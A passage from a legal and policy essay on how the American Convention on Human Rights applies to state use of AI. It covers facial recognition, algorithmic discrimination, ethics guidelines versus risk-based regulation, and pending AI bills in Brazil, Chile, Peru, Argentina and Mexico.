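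Critics are right that data protection rules can leave surveillance in place. A police force could encrypt its face database, publish a privacy notice and delete the images on time, and still have cameras at every demonstration. The objection is weaker against human rights law as a whole, which also covers protest, equality and the presumption of innocence. In Buenos Aires, for example, the Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino and the Centro de Estudios Legales y Sociales challenged the city's facial recognition system on grounds of privacy, equality and the presumption of innocence. In April 2023 the city's appeals court upheld the suspension of the system until there was adequate oversight and the public knew enough about how it worked.

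### Equality and automated systems

Bertoni says almost nothing about algorithmic discrimination in the two surveillance texts. The closest he comes is a footnote that suggests refusing someone credit after profiling them could count as a negative impact. Any account of what the Convention requires on this subject has to rely on the Court's case law and other writers.

In *Nadege Dorzema v. Dominican Republic* (2012), the Court held that an apparently neutral measure can violate the right to equality if its effects fall disproportionately on a vulnerable group, whether or not anyone meant to discriminate. This matters for software because a program has no prejudice for a claimant to prove, and its code may never mention race. Del Campo likewise reads the Convention as covering the discriminatory effects of state practices as well as discriminatory laws. She adds that states must take active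 steps to remedy existing discrimination. A welfare agency could not defend discriminatory software by saying that it had merely copied the old decisions it was trained on.

The burden of proof can also shift to the state. In *Gonzales Lluy v. Ecuador* (2015), the Court said that when a state restricts someone's rights on a ground such as race or health, the authorities must show that the decision had neither a discriminatory purpose nor a discriminatory effect. Applying this rule to automated systems would help people who cannot inspect the software. They would still need some initial evidence of unequal treatment, which they may be unable to get without the system's error rates.

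Del Campo, drawing on the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, says that states should disclose their use of algorithmic profiling, explain meaningfully how it works, identify the datasets and describe the measures taken against its risks. She also recommends a human rights impact assessment before a state uses AI in public services. Testing the data alone would not be enough, since a bad design choice can produce biased results even from perfectly representative data.

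EFF's 2024 framework, *Inter-American Standards and State Use of AI for Rights-Affecting Determinations in Latin America*, turns these principles into steps for public bodies. EFF wants an institution to decide whether to use a system before it considers how. The institution needs a legal basis and a legitimate purpose, and it has to show that the system is necessary and proportionate. It should then assess the effects on human rights, involve the people affected, allow outside scrutiny and keep monitoring the system once it is running. This order makes sense because an agency that has already signed a contract and trained its staff will find it hard to conclude that it should not have bought the system.

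None of these standards limits how large a difference in error rates a state may tolerate. They also conflict with data protection in one respect. Del Campo notes that strict data protection can make AI more expensive to develop and leave gaps in the training data that lead to discrimination. Checking a system for racial bias may require the state to record people's race, which is sensitive information.

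### A million faces a day

Suppose a city's police use live facial recognition to scan 1,000,000 people a day, of whom 10 are wanted for serious crimes. The system finds 9 of them. It also wrongly matches 0.05% of the 900,000 people in the majority population and 0.5% of the 100,000 people in a minority. These error rates are hypothetical, but Del Campo cites a 2019 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that some algorithms produced more false matches for women and for Asian, African American and Native American people.

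| | People scanned | False-match rate | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900,000 | 0.05% | 450 |
| Minority | 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 950 |

Of the 959 alerts the police receive, 9 (0.94%) are correct. The minority makes up a tenth of the people scanned but accounts for 53% of the false alerts. On average, a minority member who passes the cameras 250 times a year will trigger 1.25 false alerts a year, while someone in the majority who passes as often will trigger one every eight years. The supplier could still truthfully advertise the system as correct for 99.9% of the people it scans.

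Under the three-part test, the police would need a law that specifically allows live scanning. The law should specify who can go on the watchlist, where the cameras may operate and how long the police may keep the images. A general duty to prevent crime would hardly be precise enough. The aim of catching people wanted for serious crimes is legitimate, and the police could also argue that the system works because it found 9 of the 10.

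The police would have more trouble showing necessity. Wanted people have relatives, workplaces and addresses, so the police would have to explain why ordinary detective work could not find them. They would also have to explain why they needed to scan the whole city rather than, say, a station where they had reason to expect a particular suspect.

Proportionality depends on what happens after an alert. If an officer compares two photographs and dismisses most false matches within seconds, the harm to each person is small, although the state has still scanned a million faces. If officers stop everyone the system flags, they will stop 950 innocent people a day to catch 9. In *Fernández Prieto and Tumbeiro v. Argentina* (2020), the Court condemned police stops based on officers' impressions instead of objective facts. A computer match that is wrong 99% of the time gives an officer very little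 reason to suspect anyone, even though it looks more objective than a hunch.

The equality rules would also require the state to justify or remove the disparity between the two groups, since the minority faces ten times the risk of a false match. If the supplier cut the minority's error rate to 0.05%, the system would treat both groups alike. But there would still be 500 false alerts a day and 9 correct ones, so more than 98% of alerts would be wrong, and the system could be disproportionate even without the bias.

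A judge could reasonably reach a different view if the ten people were planning a massacre, or if the police ran the system for only one afternoon. These numbers alone do not decide the outcome, but a judge cannot apply the test properly without them, and the supplier's accuracy figure does not show them.

### Companies and late judgments

Del Campo acknowledges that the Convention's duties fall first on states and reach the private sector only indirectly. They bind the police directly, but not the company that sold them the cameras, and nobody can bring a company such as Spokeo before the Inter-American Court. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights do address companies, but they are voluntary.

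The gap is narrower when a company works for the state. A police force that buys a discriminatory system is responsible for using it, and it can refuse to sign a contract that keeps the error rates secret. States must also regulate private conduct. In *Miskito Divers v. Honduras* (2021), a case about fishing companies whose divers died or were seriously injured, the Court said that states must make businesses prevent human rights violations and answer for them. Some Latin American legal systems also let people enforce human rights against private parties in national courts. But where a state has neither such a rule nor a working regulator, the Convention offers little practical help to a person harmed by a private company's algorithm.

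The more serious objection is delay, which CAJAR's members endured for decades. National judges can act much faster, as they did in Buenos Aires, but only if somebody finds out about the system and sues. This strengthens Sebastian Smart's case for new institutions. The AAIP took a step in that direction when it suggested an impact assessment for the police protocol, although a ministry can easily ignore such a suggestion.

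The Inter-American Commission can address AI without waiting for a case to go through the national courts. It held a hearing on AI in 2025, and its free-expression rapporteur followed with the 2026 consultation on public bodies' use of AI. A report based on the replies would be soft law, but even a list of the systems in use would give lawyers and journalists a starting point.

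## Ethics guidelines, risk-based laws and Latin American AI bills

Legislatures can act on AI without waiting for a case to reach the Inter-American Court, and several in Latin America are trying to. Voluntary ethics guidelines from abroad and the European Union's AI Act, which ranks uses of AI by risk, have influenced their work. Neither fits easily with the Inter-American system, which is built on individual rights.

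### Ethics guidelines and binding law

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. According to *Rotas cruzadas*, an article on AI governance in Latin America, they intended it as a universal framework to guide states in writing their own AI laws and policies. Much of it is concrete. Under the Recommendation, nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and a human should make any final decision about life and death. Governments should assess the ethical impact of AI systems, and people should know when AI has informed a decision about them.

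The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. González Mama, Pérez Aledda and Palacios (2025) describe five principles in *Gobernanza global de la IA*. AI should serve inclusive growth and well-being, and respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. It should be transparent enough for people to know that they are dealing with a machine and to challenge its output. It should also be robust and secure, and someone should be accountable for it. Chile and Mexico are OECD members, and Argentina, Brazil and Peru have adhered to the principles as non-members.

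The best argument for guidelines is that they can be revised quickly. The OECD updated its text about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared, to deal with generative AI and deliberate misuse, while Convention 108+ has been awaiting ratifications since 2018. Guidelines can also end up in binding law. The EU, for example, adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system with small changes. In *Radiografía normativa*, a survey for the digital rights organisation Access Now, Giandana Gigena (2024) argues that soft law can set real limits if enough influential actors follow it. But because guidelines are flexible, companies can shape them to suit themselves, a concern that *Rotas cruzadas* raises about self-regulation.

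In *Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (2025), Agustina Del Campo objects that developing ethical and legal principles together may dilute duties that states already have. Suppose a public hospital uses software to rank patients for surgery, and the software favours people from richer districts. If fairness is only an ethical principle, the hospital can weigh it against cost and promise to do better. But under Articles 1.1 and 24 of the American Convention, equal treatment is a duty, and a patient can ask a judge to enforce it. If the hospital's managers follow an ethics code that omits the Convention, they may think equal treatment is optional.

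González Mama and colleagues make the same complaint about the OECD principles, which present some binding human rights norms as voluntary commitments. They also note that the G20's 2019 AI principles, which China and Russia supported, do not mention freedom of expression. A Latin American government could therefore comply fully with the G20 principles and still violate Article 13.

Careful drafting can avoid much of this. Del Campo suggests separating the areas where the law already has precise rules from those where it still needs developing. A guideline could do the same by citing the treaty article behind each principle that is already binding. In his June 2019 column, Bertoni likewise treated ethics as an addition to the law.

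Data protection authorities made similar statements. In October 2018 their international conference adopted a declaration on ethics and data protection in AI, which covered fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy by design, individual rights and discrimination. The Ibero-American Data Protection Network issued AI recommendations in June 2019. In October 2020 the international conference, by then called the Global Privacy Assembly, urged organisations to assess the effects of AI on human rights before using it, test it for bias and keep records. The AAIP belonged to both networks, but these texts do not necessarily reflect Bertoni's own views. The texts carry more weight than a company's code because many of the authorities that issued them can enforce data protection law.

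The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, requires parties to ensure that public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must also provide remedies and manage risks. The explanatory report says that the treaty is not meant to create new human rights. This fits Bertoni's preference for applying existing ones. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in the negotiations, and states outside Europe can join.

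The treaty is much weaker for companies. Each party may either apply the treaty's obligations to them or address the risks through other appropriate measures. By joining, a state already bound by the American Convention might gain more detailed duties for its own agencies, but it could leave private employers and lenders with largely the same obligations as before.

### Ranking uses by risk

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Saucedo Fernández and Schtivelband Guindi (2026), in *El desafío de regular la inteligencia artificial*, describe its four levels:

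| Level | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Scoring citizens on their behaviour | Ban |
| High | Recruitment software, medical software | Risk management, good data, documentation, human oversight |
| Transparency | Chatbots | Users must know they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal | Spam filters | No obligations under the Act |

In 2024 Bellamy and Bertoni advised legislators to regulate neurodata by risk, looking at its uses and applications rather than the technology or the data alone, a lesson they drew from the regulation of biometrics. They also warned against defining neurodata too narrowly or too broadly, and against defining key terms inconsistently. They suggested letting regulators update the definition of neurodata as the technology changes.

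The advice makes sense for much of AI. The same face-matching algorithm can unlock a phone for its owner or search a crowd of protesters, and a law on "facial recognition" that treated both uses alike would be too strict for the first or too lax for the second. Del Campo also favours focusing on uses, although she considers general and use-based rules complementary. She says general texts tend to be vague and have sometimes encouraged the belief that a technology exists in a "legal vacuum", which leads to demands for new rights.

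General-purpose models are harder to classify by use, because a model that drafts poems can also screen job applicants. The EU had to add separate rules for such models after ChatGPT appeared. Under one of these rules, a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, which is a test of the technology rather than of any particular use. Bellamy and Bertoni wrote about consumer devices such as headbands, whose uses are easier to list.

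Del Campo objects to organising regulation around risk. She accepts that this approach has advantages, because companies know more about their products than regulators do, so it makes sense to place duties on those best able to prevent harm. But a risk-based law leaves companies to identify and reduce risks that the law often defines poorly. Some of these risks have no basis in human rights law, and reducing them may restrict somebody's privacy or speech. Both the company and the supervising authority then have wide discretion.

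Her main example is the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms assess risks, including harm from lawful content. If a Latin American state required or encouraged platforms to remove such content, it could violate Article 13.

The AI Act gives companies some of the same discretion. A supplier can exempt a product in a high-risk category by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The supplier must document its reasoning, and systems that profile people cannot be exempted. But the people whose applications or complaints the software will process have no part in the assessment.

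Risk-based and rights-based approaches also differ in how they count harm. Suppose a benefits agency uses software on 50,000 applications and wrongly rejects 0.1% of them. A risk manager could reasonably call that a low error rate, but 50 people have lost money they were entitled to. Each of them has a claim to a hearing and to reasons under Article 8, however accurate the agency's other decisions were.

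Bellamy and Bertoni would probably not disagree. They expect companies to respect people's existing data rights and authorities to enforce them, with risk determining what further rules are needed. They differ from Del Campo mainly in how far they trust companies' internal procedures. They recommend that companies adopt accountability programmes and point to a framework from Bellamy's own centre, while Del Campo is more worried about companies assessing their own risks.

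A law could rank uses by risk and keep rights as a minimum if it met four conditions:

1. Anyone whom an AI system significantly affects can learn that it was used, get reasons and challenge the result, whatever the system's risk level.
2. A higher risk level adds duties for the organisation, such as testing, registration or an outside audit. A lower level never removes a person's rights.
3. The regulator can overrule a company's classification, and people affected can ask it to do so.
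4. The law names the harms that companies must reduce and does not require them to suppress lawful speech.

A state agency would also have to pass the three-part test before using a system that restricts rights, even if the law classified the system as low-risk. Suppose a city's chatbot wrongly tells a widow that she does not qualify for a housing grant, so she never applies. If the law required only that she know she was talking to a machine, the city would have complied. Under the first condition, she could demand an explanation and have her case considered.

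Limiting the first condition to significant effects would avoid most of the cost to small businesses, which might otherwise have to answer complaints about every spam filter. This brings back a threshold, and people will argue about what counts as significant, but a regulator or judge would decide instead of the supplier.

### Laws and bills in five countries

In 2024, Bertoni warned about needless neurorights reforms in Mexico, Chile and Brazil, but his warning did not cover their AI bills. The five countries below are at very different stages of AI legislation.

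| Country | Main text and latest stage | Risk | Rights | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023; before the Chamber of Deputies in October 2026 | Bans some uses, adds duties for high-risk ones | Explanation, challenge and human review for high-risk systems | Data protection authority coordinates other regulators |
| Chile | Government bill of 2024; went to the Senate in October 2025 | Four levels, close to the EU's | Mostly in the new data protection law | New data protection agency |
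| Peru | Law 31814 of 2023, with a 2025 regulation | Prohibited and high-risk uses | General principles, plus data protection law | Digital government secretariat |
| Argentina | Several competing bills in September 2025 | Differs by bill | Existing data protection law | AAIP, for personal data |
| Mexico | Four proposals in September 2025 | Differs by proposal | Existing data protection law | A ministry, for personal data |

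Brazil's bill, which the Senate approved on 10 December 2024, is the most developed of the pending proposals. It would set risk levels by assessing each system's impact on human life and fundamental rights (Brasil de Fato, 2024). This partly answers Del Campo, because it measures risk against rights. According to Saucedo Fernández and Schtivelband Guindi, the bill bans AI that manipulates people into harming themselves and AI that predicts crime from someone's personality or past behaviour. They list hiring, school admissions, access to essential services, the administration of justice and border control among its high-risk uses.

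The bill also bans live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions, including one for executing arrest warrants. A city that scanned a million faces a day to find ten wanted people might therefore comply with the bill but fail the Convention's test of necessity, and Brazilian judges would have to apply both.

Saucedo Fernández and Schtivelband Guindi also describe how the Senate changed the text. Senators deleted guidelines that would have protected workers from automated systems and made the preliminary risk assessment optional for most systems, though it remains compulsory for generative and general-purpose AI. Civil society groups blamed pressure from industry. Making the assessment optional is a serious weakness, because a company that skips it may not find out that its system is high-risk.

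The Senate also removed large-scale content recommendation from the earlier text's list of high-risk uses, leaving online content to separate legislation. Saucedo Fernández and Schtivelband Guindi object that this leaves unregulated a use of AI that directly affects free expression. They are right about the gap, but this deletion is easier to defend than the previous one because a separate law would at least make Congress debate Article 13 openly instead of leaving platforms to work out which lawful posts create a risk.

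The bill has moved slowly since then. The Senate sent it to the Chamber on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off the vote until he had talked to the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the bill would have to wait until after the elections. On 1 October it was still before the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

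Brazil has also not settled how AI will be supervised. The Senate dropped a single AI authority in favour of a network of regulators that the data protection authority would coordinate. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) reported that a companion bill from the government would create this network. The arrangement would use expertise Brazil already has, although an authority that specialises in privacy may know little about medical devices or self-driving cars.

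A committee of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies approved Bill 6706/25, which would state that data protection rules also cover data used by AI systems, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. Brazil's data protection law already covers personal data whatever the technology, so the bill may add little. It could even help a company argue that the law did not cover AI before.

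The other bill, which the same committee approved in June 2026, would give consumers a right to human review of automated decisions and require audits for discrimination, as TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reported. This would fill a gap in Brazil's data protection law, which lets people ask for a review of an automated decision but does not say that a human must carry it out. A company could therefore respond by running the same program again.

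Chile is building its data protection system alongside its AI law. A 2024 data protection law, which was due to take full effect on 1 December 2026, establishes the agency that would enforce the AI bill. Giandana Gigena recommends roughly this order, since many countries in the region need to legislate on personal data before AI. But a new agency would have to learn two complicated laws almost at once.

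Peru legislated first, with a short law in 2023 that mainly promotes AI for economic and social development. A government regulation added detailed rules on prohibited and high-risk uses two years later. The supervisor is a secretariat under the prime minister's office that also promotes digital technology across the state, so it has technical knowledge but is a poor judge of the government's own systems.

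Argentina's existing law includes the criterion on automated decisions that Bertoni's agency issued in 2019. The government has since expanded its use of AI by ministerial order. In July 2024 the security ministry created a unit to analyse past crime data with machine learning and predict future crimes. If the unit's work restricts people's rights, it may fail the three-part test for the same reason as the online patrols of 2020.

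Mexico shows how much Bertoni's approach depends on institutions. In March 2025 it abolished its independent data protection institute and gave its work to the anti-corruption ministry. People kept their data rights in law, but the ministry now handles complaints, including those about other parts of the government.

### Copying the European model

Copying the AI Act is attractive because companies that sell AI in Europe already have to test and document it, so a Latin American regulator could ask for the same documents at little extra cost. If a small country wrote its own technical rules, suppliers might ignore them or stop selling there. Legislators can also adopt the Act's risk levels but change their contents, as Brazil's bill does.

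But the Act is largely a product safety law for the EU's internal market. It relies on European standards bodies, organisations that certify products, and market surveillance authorities in 27 countries. A legislature can quickly copy the requirement for conformity assessments, but training people to carry them out would take years. The model is also changing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk obligations, some of them until August 2028.

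A copied law may also lose its connection to human rights. *Rotas cruzadas* notes that the EU's Act refers expressly to the European human rights system, while most AI policy documents promise to protect human rights without naming any right or treaty. The Regional Agenda for Digital Transformation, which the American states adopted in 2022, has this problem. A Latin American bill that copied the Act without its European references would need to refer to the American Convention instead.

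González Mama and colleagues expect the first binding risk-based laws to become models for others and draw even more attention away from rights. They cite an estimate that Latin America has contributed only 5% of the world's AI norms, which increases the chance that its countries will adopt rules written for other places. The OAS published its own guidelines on data governance and AI in 2024, but Saucedo Fernández and Schtivelband Guindi report that its members have not agreed on a common regional framework.

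Regional law is also insufficient on its own. The Convention gives a rejected job applicant the right to equal treatment, but it does not specify how engineers should test recruitment software or what records they should keep, as European-style rules do. If a public employer's software rejected Indigenous applicants more often, those records could give those applicants the initial evidence they usually lack. Legislators would do better to take the technical duties from Europe, and the rights and limits on the state from the Convention.

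Mexico must also take into account the USMCA, its trade agreement with the United States and Canada. Bertoni took part in a panel on AI, data governance and regulatory harmonisation under the agreement, at a forum in Washington for Mexico's legislature. *AI, Data Governance, and Regulatory Harmonization under the USMCA*, an account of the panel by American University Washington College of Law, lists topics such as data flows between countries and the balance between innovation and social risks, but includes none of his remarks.

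Under Article 19.16 of the agreement, Mexico generally may not require a company from another member country to hand over its source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of selling software in Mexico. A regulator or court may still require access for a specific investigation or inspection. A Mexican AI law could therefore let an authority examine a hiring program after complaints of discrimination, but requiring every foreign supplier to deposit its code before making a sale would probably breach the agreement.
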